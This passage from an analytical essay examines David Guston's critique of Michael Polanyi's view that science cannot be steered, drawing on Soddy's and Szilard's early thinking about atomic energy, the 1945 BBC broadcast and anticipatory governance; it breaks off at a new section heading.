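# David Guston's "The Pumpkin or the Tiger?": Polanyi, Soddy and anticipating emerging technologies

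## Guston's essay and the scientists it compares

In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger* (2012), David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, asks whether a society can prepare for the effects of scientific research when nobody can predict its findings. He draws on the history of the atomic bomb, and especially on the contrast between two chemists. Michael Polanyi held that no one can foresee or steer science, while Frederick Soddy began writing about the energy inside the atom four decades before the bomb. The essay appeared in *Minerva*, a journal of science policy, and contributes to a long dispute over how much say people outside the laboratory should have in what scientists do.

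The title comes from a thought experiment. Guston asks the reader to imagine a jigsaw puzzle that works like the board game in the film *Jumanji*, in which whatever the puzzle shows becomes real when someone fits the last piece. Partway through, many of the pieces are orange and many are black, so the picture could be a pumpkin or a tiger. The question is whether the players should carry on, since they cannot know which it is, or start thinking about what happens if it is a tiger.

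Guston takes the jigsaw puzzle from Polanyi, his opponent. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi used a giant puzzle to explain how scientists co-ordinate their work without a director. Each helper watches the others and fits whichever piece their progress has just made possible. Nothing happens to Polanyi's helpers when they finish, so Guston adds a rule that gives finishing consequences. But the image partly works against him, because a jigsaw's picture is fixed at the factory. The solvers can prepare for the tiger or stop work, but they cannot turn it into a pumpkin. Guston does not think technology is fixed in this way. He stresses that no straight line ran from Einstein's physics to a bomb dropped on a city, and that the wartime scientists could have taken wrong turnings, as their German counterparts did. His argument needs to show both that people can be caught unprepared and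 that they have a choice, but the puzzle illustrates only the first well.

### The argument in outline

Guston argues that preparing does not require predicting. A prediction is a claim that a particular outcome will happen, or will happen with some stated probability. Anticipation means thinking through several possible outcomes to be ready for them, without claiming to know which will occur. On Guston's reading, Polanyi assumed that anyone who wants to steer science towards good ends must first predict its results, and concluded that science cannot be steered because its results cannot be predicted. Guston agrees that nobody can predict these results in the strict sense, but denies that this makes steering impossible.

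Guston starts with Polanyi's claim that science moves by unpredictable steps, which Polanyi illustrated with a story about a BBC radio programme in January 1945. He contrasts this with Soddy's public lectures and writings on atomic energy, which were hopeful at first and later alarmed. Guston calls the pair "almost a natural experiment" because both were eminent chemists, yet Soddy foresaw the use of atomic energy three decades ahead and Polanyi failed to foresee it a few months ahead. That label is too generous, since a natural experiment needs cases that are alike except in the respect under study, and the investigator should not have picked them for their results. Soddy and Polanyi differed in age, specialism and politics, and they make a good story precisely because one of them turned out to be right. Guston partly concedes the point by saying outright that Soddy's foresight does not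 prove prediction possible. He mainly uses the comparison to show that Soddy thought outcomes worth discussing while most of the relevant knowledge was still missing, and Polanyi did not.

Guston next discusses Leo Szilard, the physicist who in 1933 thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the mechanism Soddy had lacked, and then tried to keep it secret. Szilard is important to the argument because he acted on the possibility of atomic weapons with some success, while Soddy, by Guston's own account, failed to persuade either the public or scientists like Polanyi that such weapons were a foreseeable danger.

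Guston then moves from these two men to institutions. Few scientists could sacrifice as much as Soddy did, so Guston wants social scientists, the public and laboratory researchers to share the work by thinking about outcomes together while the research is under way. He calls this programme anticipatory governance and describes its aim as building society's capacity to manage new technologies while they can still be managed.

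The essay ends by returning to the radio broadcast. Using the BBC's transcript, Guston accuses Polanyi of misreporting it in 1962 to protect the autonomy of science, the principle that scientists, not outside authorities, should choose research problems. The accusation is serious, and Polanyi could no longer answer it. Guston's thesis doesn't depend on it, though, because how accurately Polanyi described the broadcast doesn't determine whether he was right about steering science.

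### Guston and *Minerva*

When the essay came out, Guston was a professor of politics and global studies at Arizona State University. His curriculum vitae also lists him at that time as co-director of the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) and director of its Center for Nanotechnology in Society. The centre studied the social effects of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, while chemists and engineers were still developing it. According to CSPO, the centre received about $13 million from the US National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2016. In the essay, Guston presents this centre and a sister centre in Santa Barbara as early attempts at anticipatory governance, so he was writing from experience and also making the case for his own programme. He is now Foundation Professor in Arizona State's School for the Future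 of Innovation in Society, which he directed from 2015 to 2021, and an associate vice provost in the university's Global Futures Laboratory.

*Minerva* was an apt place for Guston to dispute *The Republic of Science*. The sociologist Edward Shils founded the journal in 1962, and *The Republic of Science* appeared in its first issue. Guston's essay appeared in the fiftieth-anniversary issue.

In the same volume, the historian Elena Aronova (2012), in *The Congress for Cultural Freedom, Minerva, and the Quest for Instituting "Science Studies"*, describes how *Minerva* came to publish that text. Shils and Polanyi were both active in the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist association of intellectuals. Press reports in 1967 revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the Congress, although people in it had written a great deal about keeping governments out of scholarship. *Minerva*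 grew out of a study group on science policy that Shils ran for the Congress. The Congress often commissioned opposing papers for others to debate, and Shils used the same method in the journal. He asked Polanyi for an essay and set against it one by Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on how a democracy should decide which very expensive scientific projects to fund.

Polanyi drew replies at once. As Aronova recounts, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin wrote in 1964 that Polanyi's campaign had had a point in the 1930s, when state control of science was a real threat, but that his protests had since become needlessly insistent. Toulmin thought the urgent question was how to fit self-governing science into the wider community of citizens. Guston's complaint therefore has a precedent in *Minerva* itself, to which he adds the history of Soddy, Szilard and the transcript.

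### Decay, atomic energy and the chain reaction

An atom consists of a tiny, dense nucleus with electrons around it. Burning coal, or any other chemical change, rearranges only the electrons. But the nuclei of some heavy elements, among them uranium and radium, are unstable. From time to time one of them throws out a particle, and what remains is an atom of a different element. This is radioactive decay, and Rutherford and Soddy (1903), in *Radioactive Change*, were the first to give a full account of it. No one can say when a particular atom will decay, yet a large collection behaves with great regularity. If a sample starts with N₀ atoms, the number left after a time t is

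N = N₀ × (½)^(t/T)

where T is the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. For radium it is about 1,600 years.

Each decay releases energy, and Rutherford and Soddy saw that the total was, weight for weight, millions of times what any chemical reaction gives. This is atomic energy, the energy held in the nucleus (a part of the atom that physicists had not yet identified in 1903). Einstein's equation of 1905, E = mc², relates the energy released, E, to the mass that disappears, m, and the speed of light, c, which is 300 million metres per second. Because c² is so large, the loss of one gram yields 9 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the heat from burning 3,000 tonnes of coal. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium makes about one gram disappear. Rutherford and Soddy had their estimate two years before Einstein had his equation, so one could take atomic energy seriously without knowing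 any relativity.

For thirty years the obstacle was the rate at which radioactive decay released energy. Heat, pressure and ordinary chemical treatment do not speed it up. Soddy could say how much energy was there, but he did not know how to release it quickly or how to control the release.

A chain reaction avoids this problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it and it can get inside. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking in 1933 that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could keep the process going by itself. Each splitting would cause two more, so the number would double at every step. After eighty doublings it would reach about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons, the sequence takes about a millionth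 of a second.

In practice some neutrons escape through the surface or get absorbed without splitting anything. Whether the reaction continues depends on k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power station, and well above 1 it can explode. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so there is a minimum size, the critical mass, at which the reaction sustains itself. Szilard had worked all this out in outline before he knew of any element that could sustain such a reaction. Uranium turned out to be that element. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that it undergoes fission, breaking in two when it absorbs a neutron.

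### Polanyi, Soddy and Szilard

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) came from Budapest and had a medical degree and a doctorate in physical chemistry. According to the historian Mary Jo Nye, in *Scientific Practice and Politics*, he made his name in Berlin by studying how fast chemical reactions go and why, and by 1935 he had visited Russia four times and become a fierce critic of central planning. In 1940, by Guston's account, he founded the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose British scientists who wanted to direct research towards social needs. After the war he exchanged his chair of chemistry for one in social studies. By the time he wrote *The Republic of Science*, he had been defending the autonomy of science for more than twenty years. It matters to Guston's case that Polanyi also knew the relevant science and people. In 1934 he spoke directly after Soddy at a Royal Society discussion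 of heavy hydrogen, and Szilard was an old friend.

Guston gets one date in Polanyi's life wrong. He twice ties Polanyi's flight from Germany to the Nuremberg laws, the race laws that the Nazi regime passed in September 1935. Nye shows that Polanyi turned down a post at Manchester after a visit in 1932, reopened the discussion once Hitler had taken office in January 1933 and begun purging the civil service, and moved that same year. Guston's own reference list conflicts with the later date, since it dates the heavy-hydrogen discussion, where he has Polanyi newly arrived in Manchester, to 1934. The error doesn't undermine Guston's thesis, but he uses the episode to portray Polanyi as slow to see what was coming, and the wrong date makes Polanyi seem about two years slower than he was. Szilard, who had urged Polanyi to leave, remembered him as incredulous just after the Reichstag fire of February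 1933. By the middle of the year Szilard, in London, had heard that Polanyi wanted the Manchester job after all.

Frederick Soddy (1877–1956) was an English chemist who worked with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal from 1900 and then took up a post at Glasgow. Six free public lectures he gave there in 1908 became a popular book, *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, largely for the theory of isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ in mass. The First World War shook his confidence in what governments would do with science, and he gave much of his later life to economics and social reform, which badly damaged his scientific reputation. Guston recommends only the earlier Soddy, the working researcher who told the public where his research might lead. He writes that the later Soddy "forfeited too much, and achieved too little" to be a model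 for anyone.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, taught in Berlin until the spring of 1933, keeping two suitcases packed in case he had to leave. In London he helped set up the Academic Assistance Council, which found posts for scholars whom the Nazis had dismissed. He had not worked in nuclear physics before that year. Szilard credited his sense of what a chain reaction would mean to H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes a war with atomic bombs and is dedicated to Soddy's book on radium. He also discussed the chain reaction with Polanyi in the mid-1930s, when he was looking for money to test it. Szilard therefore links Soddy and Polanyi, and because of him Guston finds it hard to believe that Polanyi had never connected Einstein's physics with any practical use.

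### Dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1903 | Rutherford and Soddy publish "Radioactive Change"; Soddy uses the term "atomic energy", perhaps for the first time |
| 1905 | Einstein publishes the special theory of relativity |
| 1909 | Soddy publishes *The Interpretation of Radium* |
| 1914 | Wells publishes *The World Set Free* |
| 1933 | Polanyi moves to Manchester; Szilard conceives the chain reaction |
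| 1934 | Szilard applies for a patent on it; Soddy and Polanyi speak at the Royal Society |
| 1938–39 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission; Szilard enlists Einstein to warn President Roosevelt |
| 1940 | Polanyi founds the Society for Freedom in Science |
| January 1945 | Polanyi and Bertrand Russell take a question about relativity on BBC radio |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
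| 1962 | Polanyi recalls the broadcast in the first issue of *Minerva* |

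## Polanyi's argument that science cannot be steered, and Guston's case against it

Polanyi begins his case against steering science by asking how thousands of scientists who take orders from nobody avoid wasting their effort. He first argues that they do co-ordinate, by comparing them with women shelling peas together. The women would shell just as many peas in separate rooms, because none of them depends on the rest. But scientists who lost all contact with each other would soon use up the problems they already knew about, and research would stop. Polanyi calls the way scientists co-ordinate mutual adjustment. Each scientist reads what the others have published and chooses the next problem accordingly.

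Polanyi uses the jigsaw to show why a director could not do better. If the organiser divides the pieces equally among helpers who work alone, hardly any of the pieces in one helper's pile will fit together. Giving each helper a duplicate set is little better, since each then works at the speed of one person. The group gains only when all the helpers work on the same puzzle in sight of each other. A director who told each helper which piece to place would limit the group to what the director alone can notice. Polanyi borrows the phrase "invisible hand" from Adam Smith, who applied it to markets. He treats the market as a special case of mutual adjustment, in which people respond to prices as scientists respond to published results.

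Polanyi wanted funds to move towards the fields where the best work was appearing, with scientists judging what was best. He argued that no one can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring specialisms, and these overlapping areas of competence link fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. So research in his republic is steered in a sense, but only by scientists and only on scientific merit.

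His argument against steering by anyone else runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists co-ordinate by responding to each other's latest results.
2. Nobody knows what the finished picture will be, so science advances one step at a time, and no one can predict the steps.
3. A practical benefit usually depends on further discoveries, which no one can predict either. Benefits are therefore "doubly unpredictable".
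4. Anyone who wants to steer research towards a benefit must foresee which research will produce it.
5. Outsiders can therefore stop science or damage it, but they cannot shape it.

Polanyi never states the fourth step, though the argument needs it. He also has a reason for leaving science alone that doesn't depend on prediction. He says that guiding research towards an outside purpose means deflecting it from the advancement of science. If that is right, even planners with perfect foresight would lose some discoveries in getting the benefits they wanted.

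### The fear of planned science

The planners Polanyi had in mind were mostly British. In August 1938 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a division for the social relations of science, largely in the hope of guiding research. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers held a large meeting in London, attended by many distinguished scientists, and resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself. Polanyi thought that reports of Soviet science serving the Five-Year Plans had encouraged the planners. He saw their movement as an offshoot of the French and Russian revolutions, which aimed to remake society deliberately, and he pointed out that the Soviet state had stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years.

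By 1962 Polanyi believed the movement had petered out, and he offered the failure of one British scheme as proof that this was inevitable. In 1945 the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Royal Society sent its recommendations to the universities, and they had almost no effect. The chemists had called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, mentioned this to him.

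Polanyi compares the episode to the great impossibility principles of physics and says it showed that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the Royal Society had no money to give the universities and no posts to withhold, so it could only write to them. Its failure is poor evidence about what an authority with a budget could achieve.

### Guston's two objections

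Guston attacks the fourth step by distinguishing anticipation from prediction. As a point of logic, the objection is surely correct, since a town can set up a fire brigade without predicting which house will burn. But the objection has a gap, because steering science means changing what research produces, not just preparing for it as a fire brigade prepares for fires. Changing what research produces requires at least some idea of which lines of work make which outcomes more likely.

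Guston's other objection, which concerns the radio story, does not quite address Polanyi's actual argument. Guston takes Polanyi to reason that nobody could have thought of the bomb because he and Russell were clever and did not think of it. That would be a terrible argument, especially as thousands of people were building the bomb at the time. But Polanyi admits that he and Russell should perhaps have done better, and he rests his argument mainly on Einstein, who could not have had the bomb in mind when he started work on relativity.

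Polanyi is right about Einstein. He dates the beginning of Einstein's work to about 1895, a year before anyone had discovered radioactivity. Guston replies that Soddy's forecasts refute the claim, but Soddy based them on radioactivity and made them from 1903 onwards. They are evidence of what later scientists could have foreseen, not of what Einstein could have foreseen in the 1890s. Polanyi's argument is strong for a person choosing a problem at the outset, but it weakens as scientists make the missing discoveries. By 1934, when Szilard was looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, they had already made most of the "dozen or more" discoveries that Polanyi mentions.

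### How far the two disagree

Guston overstates the disagreement at the start of his essay. He writes that Polanyi called preparing for the results of science "impossible and nonsensical", but Polanyi used those words about the aim of guiding science "into socially beneficent channels" and does not discuss preparation.

Guston also has Polanyi say that the practical *consequences* of science are doubly unpredictable, where Polanyi wrote "benefits". The difference matters because securing a benefit takes more knowledge than averting a harm. A planner has to bring about every discovery that a benefit depends on, but can avert a harm by blocking any one of the discoveries it requires. Guston has some excuse for the change, since the bomb is not an obvious benefit and Polanyi himself calls it one of the "future consequences" of relativity.

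Polanyi limits his claim in other ways that Guston doesn't mention. He sets aside the "vast amount" of research in industrial and government laboratories. He accepts that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and that a society may come to abhor science and shut down whole branches of it. Together, these exceptions cover the building of the atomic bomb. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a weapon when they discovered fission, but the American government then organised an enormous project to build one. Polanyi's main example of the unpredictability of science is therefore also an example of a state successfully directing scientists towards a practical goal.

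Polanyi and Guston can both be right if Polanyi means only that nobody can direct basic research towards chosen benefits, and Guston means only that a society can prepare for what research may bring. Their real disagreement is over who should have a say in research. Polanyi wanted academic science to be "exterritorial", governed by scientific opinion, with no role for the popular will in the pursuit of excellence. He expected voters to pay for science anyway, out of the same curiosity that had made the new astronomy popular in the newspapers. Guston wants the public to discuss research while it is under way, and he wants social scientists to work alongside natural scientists in the hope of changing some of their laboratory decisions. Polanyi would probably have called that interference even if nobody involved made a single prediction. To answer him fully, Guston would have to show that such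 involvement does science little harm or that its benefits outweigh the harm, and his distinction between anticipation and prediction shows neither.

### The broadcast of 8 January 1945

According to Polanyi's 1962 account, he and Russell "were asked about the possible technical uses" of relativity on *The Brains Trust*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel answered listeners' questions. Neither could think of any. Within a few months the first atomic bomb exploded, and Einstein's equation was soon on the cover of *Time* magazine.

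Guston checked the BBC's transcript and found something different. Russell and Polanyi shared the panel with a doctor who sat in Parliament, a psychoanalyst the programme did not name and a teller of science stories. Towards the end, the chairman read out a question from a Dr Birch in Newport, who wanted to know if the truth of relativity made "any practical difference". Polanyi readily answered that in the long run the difference might be profound, because relativity was leading to a picture of the world closer to the medieval one than to Newton's. In this picture, the contents of the world arise from its structure, as if somebody had built them into the walls.

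Polanyi misdescribed the question and left out the answer he had given. Guston adds that the answer concerned general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, whereas the equation behind the 1962 story belongs to the special theory of 1905. That is broadly fair, although Polanyi spoke of relativity as a whole and "particularly" of more general forms that had appeared "since Einstein's work". Guston also concedes that "practical difference" is ambiguous. Dr Birch may have been asking about technology, or about whether relativity mattered to ordinary people. Polanyi offered no technical use in the words Guston quotes, which is consistent with his statement that he could think of none.

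Russell's answer might help settle what the panel took the question to mean, but Guston does not quote it. His contributions to the programme from 1944 to 1947 are due to appear in volume 24 of Russell's *Collected Papers*, which is still in progress, according to McMaster University's *Volumes 12-34 of the Collected Papers*.

Guston describes the programme as live, but it was probably recorded. According to BRACERS, the McMaster catalogue of Russell's correspondence, the panel recorded one session on Monday 30 October 1944, and the BBC planned to broadcast it on the Tuesday evening. The December session was also recorded on a Monday, and 8 January was a Monday. The panellists did not see the questions beforehand and did not have to answer all of them. Polanyi was therefore speaking without preparation, and his failure to think of something in a few seconds is weak evidence about what he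 knew, let alone about what anyone could foresee.

### Is the bomb an application of relativity?

By an application of relativity, Polanyi meant that the energy of the explosion came "at the expense of mass". The amount is easy to work out. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, which means that it released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. One kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so the total was about 6.3 × 10¹³ joules. Rearranging E = mc² gives

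m = E/c² = (6.3 × 10¹³) / (9 × 10¹⁶) = 0.0007 kg

or about 0.7 grams, less than the weight of a paper clip.

But the equation does not explain why the bomb explodes. A uranium nucleus contains 92 protons, which repel each other electrically. When the nucleus splits, this repulsion drives the two halves apart at great speed. A physicist can estimate the energy released from the repulsion alone, without using relativity. The equation then gives the corresponding loss of mass. It applies equally to a coal fire, where the loss is too small to weigh.

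Relativity still helped people work out where atomic energy might be found. Szilard first suspected that beryllium might sustain a chain reaction because, on the published figures, its nucleus was heavier than the pieces it could break into, so by relativity splitting it should release energy. (One of those figures, the mass of helium, was wrong.) Even so, someone could know a great deal about atomic energy without thinking of it as a use for Einstein's theory.

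Russell seems to have been such a person. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), an article he was writing three days after Hiroshima, he attributed the explosion to the crowding of particles that attract and repel each other inside the nucleus. He named Rutherford, Bohr, Heisenberg and Schrödinger, but did not mention Einstein or relativity. He also wrote that scientists had foreseen the possibility of an atomic explosive for more than forty years. The editor's notes quote Russell's own 1923 forecast that research on the atom would probably lead to deadlier explosives than any yet invented. So if he really failed to name a technical use for relativity in January 1945, it was not because he was unaware that atomic weapons might be possible.

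### What Polanyi knew

Guston thinks it "implausible" that Polanyi had never connected special relativity with anything practical. He relies on three pieces of evidence, which vary greatly in strength.

The weakest concerns H. G. Wells. In an interview with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in February 1962, Polanyi said that he had read Wells "as a youngster", that Wells had predicted a great war, and that he had planned to make his scientific discoveries before it came. Guston concludes that Polanyi had read *The World Set Free*, the novel with the atomic bombs. Polanyi does not name it in the words Guston quotes, and the dates fit badly. The novel came out in 1914, when Polanyi was in his early twenties and had only months to plan his career before the war began. Wells had already described a great war in *The War in the Air* (1908), which fits Polanyi's recollection better.

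Polanyi's acquaintance with Soddy doesn't prove much either. Polanyi certainly knew of Soddy as a chemist, since he spoke right after him at the Royal Society. But Guston acknowledges that Polanyi may not have known Soddy's popular writing on atomic energy.

Szilard's evidence is far better. He recalled wanting £2,000 to have somebody test all 92 elements, one by one, for a nuclear chain reaction. The physicists he approached showed no enthusiasm. Chemists already knew of chemical chain reactions, so he tried Chaim Weizmann, a well-known chemist and Zionist leader. Weizmann asked Polanyi whether he should find the money. When Polanyi next met Szilard, he told him about this and said he thought the experiment ought to be done.

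Szilard taped this recollection about a quarter of a century later, and he does not say whether he and Polanyi talked about bombs. But he had no obvious reason to invent the story, which means that Polanyi had taken the release of atomic energy seriously enough to recommend spending money on it. Szilard also mentions a note in *Nature* in March 1939, in which the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his co-workers reported that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits and that a chain reaction might follow. Guston does not use this evidence, but it strengthens his case. A physical chemist who had supported the search for just such an element is unlikely to have missed the news that one had been found. Polanyi almost certainly knew in January 1945 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. It is much less clear whether he thought of it as a use for relativity.

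### Why the 1962 account is wrong

Guston considers whether Polanyi had the bomb in mind during the broadcast and avoided mentioning it out of patriotism, and he admits that nobody can know. This is possible, but the broadcast can be explained without it. Dr Birch had not specifically asked about technology, and a chemist who was turning into a philosopher would naturally discuss how modern physics relates to older pictures of the world. Guston also points out that discretion cannot explain what Polanyi wrote in 1962, when there was no secret left to keep. Guston's explanation is that Polanyi "was covering for the autonomy of science".

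Guston does not discuss a simpler possibility, that Polanyi misremembered. Seventeen years had passed, and the public had come to see the bomb as Einstein's equation in action. Polanyi himself mentions the *Time* cover. He may well have remembered talking about relativity on the radio just before Hiroshima without mentioning its uses, and could then easily have come to believe that he had been asked about them and had failed to answer. The story doesn't flatter him, and he could have argued from Einstein's position without it. But the mistake gave him exactly the illustration he wanted for a cause he had championed for more than twenty years. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is Guston's only evidence of intent. He shows that the account is inaccurate, but not that Polanyi knew it was.

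The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Guston's essay, which earlier presents Polanyi as the chemist who missed the bomb from a few months away and sat "dumbfounded" in the studio beside Russell. If Polanyi had known about chain reactions for ten years, he can hardly serve as an example of a scientist who failed to foresee them. The contrast with Soddy would then be that Soddy told the public what he thought might happen, while Polanyi kept it to himself. Guston could have used that contrast well, since his quarrel with Polanyi is mainly about responsibility and only secondarily about foresight.

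## What Soddy and Szilard foresaw about atomic energy, and what their warnings achieved

Guston credits Soddy with foreseeing the atomic bomb three decades ahead. Soddy made several different predictions about atomic energy between 1903 and 1915, and not all of them came true.

### Soddy's forecasts, 1903 to 1915

In a magazine article of May 1903, Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" and thought it might need only a suitable detonator to go off. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, count him as the first person to alert the public to the dangers of the new science. But no detonator could set off the whole planet, because most of it consists of stable elements. In 1904 Soddy explained another obstacle. Unlike in a chemical explosive, the break-up of one radioactive atom doesn't set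 off the next. Soddy had no idea how to overcome this, but Szilard's chain reaction would do so thirty years later.

*The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) is mostly hopeful. Soddy imagined that people who could release atomic energy would make deserts habitable, thaw the poles and hardly need to work for their bread. In *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, Soddy (1912) argued that the valuable product of transmutation would be energy, not the gold that alchemists had dreamed of making. He supposed that heavier elements hold more internal energy than lighter ones, so turning silver into gold would probably be ruinously expensive. When transmutation did release energy, the new substances left over would be worth little more than ash.

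H. G. Wells took the idea from Soddy's book and applied it to war. In *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. The bombs work by greatly speeding up radioactive decay, which nobody has ever managed to do. Scientific American's May 1914 review, reprinted as *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced the bombs to Soddy. Soddy in turn learned from Wells. Guston recounts that in October 1914 Soddy told his new chemistry students at Aberdeen that research could serve evil as well as good, and described the novel as "perhaps after all not so fanciful".

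By then Europe was at war, and Soddy was watching governments use the Haber process, a method of fixing nitrogen for fertiliser, to make high explosives. In a lecture in November 1915 he gave the warning on which Guston's comparison rests. He said that atoms hold nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever obtained from the same weight of matter. If someone found a way to release it in an instant, one pound would equal 150 tons of dynamite, and people would have to learn to live without war. He admitted that nobody knew how to release the energy, but added "not yet". His figures don't quite agree, since 150 tons is only about 340,000 pounds. A pound of uranium that splits completely releases about sixty times as much energy as his dynamite figure.

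Soddy still had hopes for atomic energy alongside his fears. Only six months before his warning, according to Today in Science History, he had told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that it could give anyone "a private sun of his own". Both lectures relied on the same physics, from which he could learn how much energy there was but not what governments would do with it. For that he drew on politics, history, science fiction, religion and ancient alchemy, which had also influenced his laboratory work. This supports Guston's case for bringing other kinds of knowledge into scientific work.

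### How good a natural experiment?

Guston contrasts Soddy's success with Polanyi's failure on the radio, but the two men faced different questions. Soddy chose his own subject, had worked on it for more than a decade, and asked what would follow if someone found a way to release atomic energy. Polanyi was answering a listener's question on the spot. Soddy was also lucky, because if uranium gave off too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, his 1915 lecture would be a curiosity, like the 1903 idea of an exploding planet.

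A better test would include the people who were wrong. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of statements about atomic energy, including these:

| Year | Speaker | View |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Rutherford | Anyone who could control the rate of decay would get enormous energy from a little matter |
| 1911 | William Ramsay, chemist | Radium that gave up its energy as fast as guncotton would be an "undreamt-of explosive", but radium is very scarce |
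| 1920 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | Atomic energy keeps the stars hot; people may one day use it for their well-being or their suicide |
| 1922 | Francis Aston, physicist | The hydrogen in a pint of water could drive a liner across the Atlantic and back |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | People will inevitably gain this power, and scientists must hold themselves responsible for the results |
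| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Success will come, but only after travel to the moon |
| 1930 | Robert Millikan, physicist | The creator has made nature foolproof, so people cannot do "titanic physical damage" |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | A reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons would solve the problem |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The more physicists learn about nuclear reactions, the remoter the goal seems |

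Pierre Curie also said, in his 1905 Nobel lecture, that radium could be dangerous in criminal hands, but he had just described how it burns living tissue and was not talking about bombs.

These statements support Guston against Polanyi on one point, because they show that eminent scientists thought about atomic weapons long before anyone could build one. They also make Soddy look much less like a lone prophet. But they raise a difficulty that Guston doesn't discuss. A government that asked for advice in 1936 would have found Bohr and Rutherford, two of the best-qualified people in the world, among the doubters, and would have had no good reason to believe Soddy instead. Nobody on either side foresaw fission, although Badash and colleagues think physicists already had the data to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Guston can reply that a society can prepare without knowing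 who is right, but it still has to decide how much effort each possibility deserves.

### Szilard's idea and his patents

In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was talking "moonshine". Guston treats this as a mistake that Szilard put right, but in the version that the *New York Times* printed, Rutherford was speaking only of present means and present knowledge. Within those limits he was correct. Physicists were then splitting lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and only about one proton in a hundred million succeeded. Each success released some 17 million electronvolts (one electronvolt is the energy a proton gains from one volt). Even at a modest 20,000 volts, the hundred million protons needed for one success used up

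10⁸ × 20,000 = 2 × 10¹² electronvolts

which is more than 100,000 times what came out.

Szilard recalled that a newspaper report of this speech set him thinking, and that the idea of a neutron chain reaction came to him as he crossed a London street. Badash and colleagues, however, report that he first went to Rutherford with a chain reaction that used charged particles. Alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and each proton would split a lithium nucleus into two more alpha particles. With one success in a hundred million, each splitting would have caused, on average, at most about 0.00000002 further splittings (k). "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned him towards neutrons.

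Beryllium, the first element he considered, was also a mistake, because the published mass of helium was too low. He hoped that a neutron would make its nucleus fall apart into two helium nuclei and a spare neutron. In atomic mass units, by modern measurements, those pieces weigh

2 × 4.0026 + 1.0087 = 9.0139

while the beryllium nucleus with its electrons weighs only 9.0122. The pieces are heavier than the whole, so the split absorbs energy.

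From March 1934 Szilard filed several British patent applications. One led to a public patent on making radioactive elements with neutrons. He assigned another, on the chain reaction, to the Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard warned the government of a small but real chance of building explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

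Guston conflates Szilard's idea of a chain reaction with his patent application. He dates to 1933 Szilard's remark that this was the first serious discussion of a chain reaction and of critical mass, and that, having read Wells, he "did not want this…to become public". The omitted word is "patent", and in Szilard's memoir the remark is about the application of spring 1934. Szilard wanted to keep a technical document out of print, but he was quite willing to describe the idea to British physicists, including G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett. Wells also influenced him less than Guston implies. Szilard had read the novel in 1932 as pure fiction, and it had not made him wonder whether such things were possible. Once he had thought of a chain reaction, he knew from the novel what one would mean.

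In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that Szilard was mainly trying to hide anything. He thinks Szilard used a secret patent to force military experts to look at the idea, and hoped they would pay for research. Szilard later said he wanted secrecy because of the danger of violent explosions, and he may well have had both aims. Wellerstein also thinks people had good reason to regard Szilard as something of a crank in 1934. The patent depended on a process that nobody had observed, and it included imaginary particles made of two or four neutrons. Wellerstein's assessment seems fair, although one passage in the original application did name uranium and thorium as unstable elements of the kind a chain reaction would need.

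Grace conducted the interview for a study of Szilard that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2015, in the hope of finding lessons about advanced AI. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises the study, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. Its main effect was probably on Szilard, who kept thinking about the problem. But after experiments ruled out indium, another candidate, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. In January he heard that Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, and cancelled his letter by telegram.

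### A 10 per cent chance

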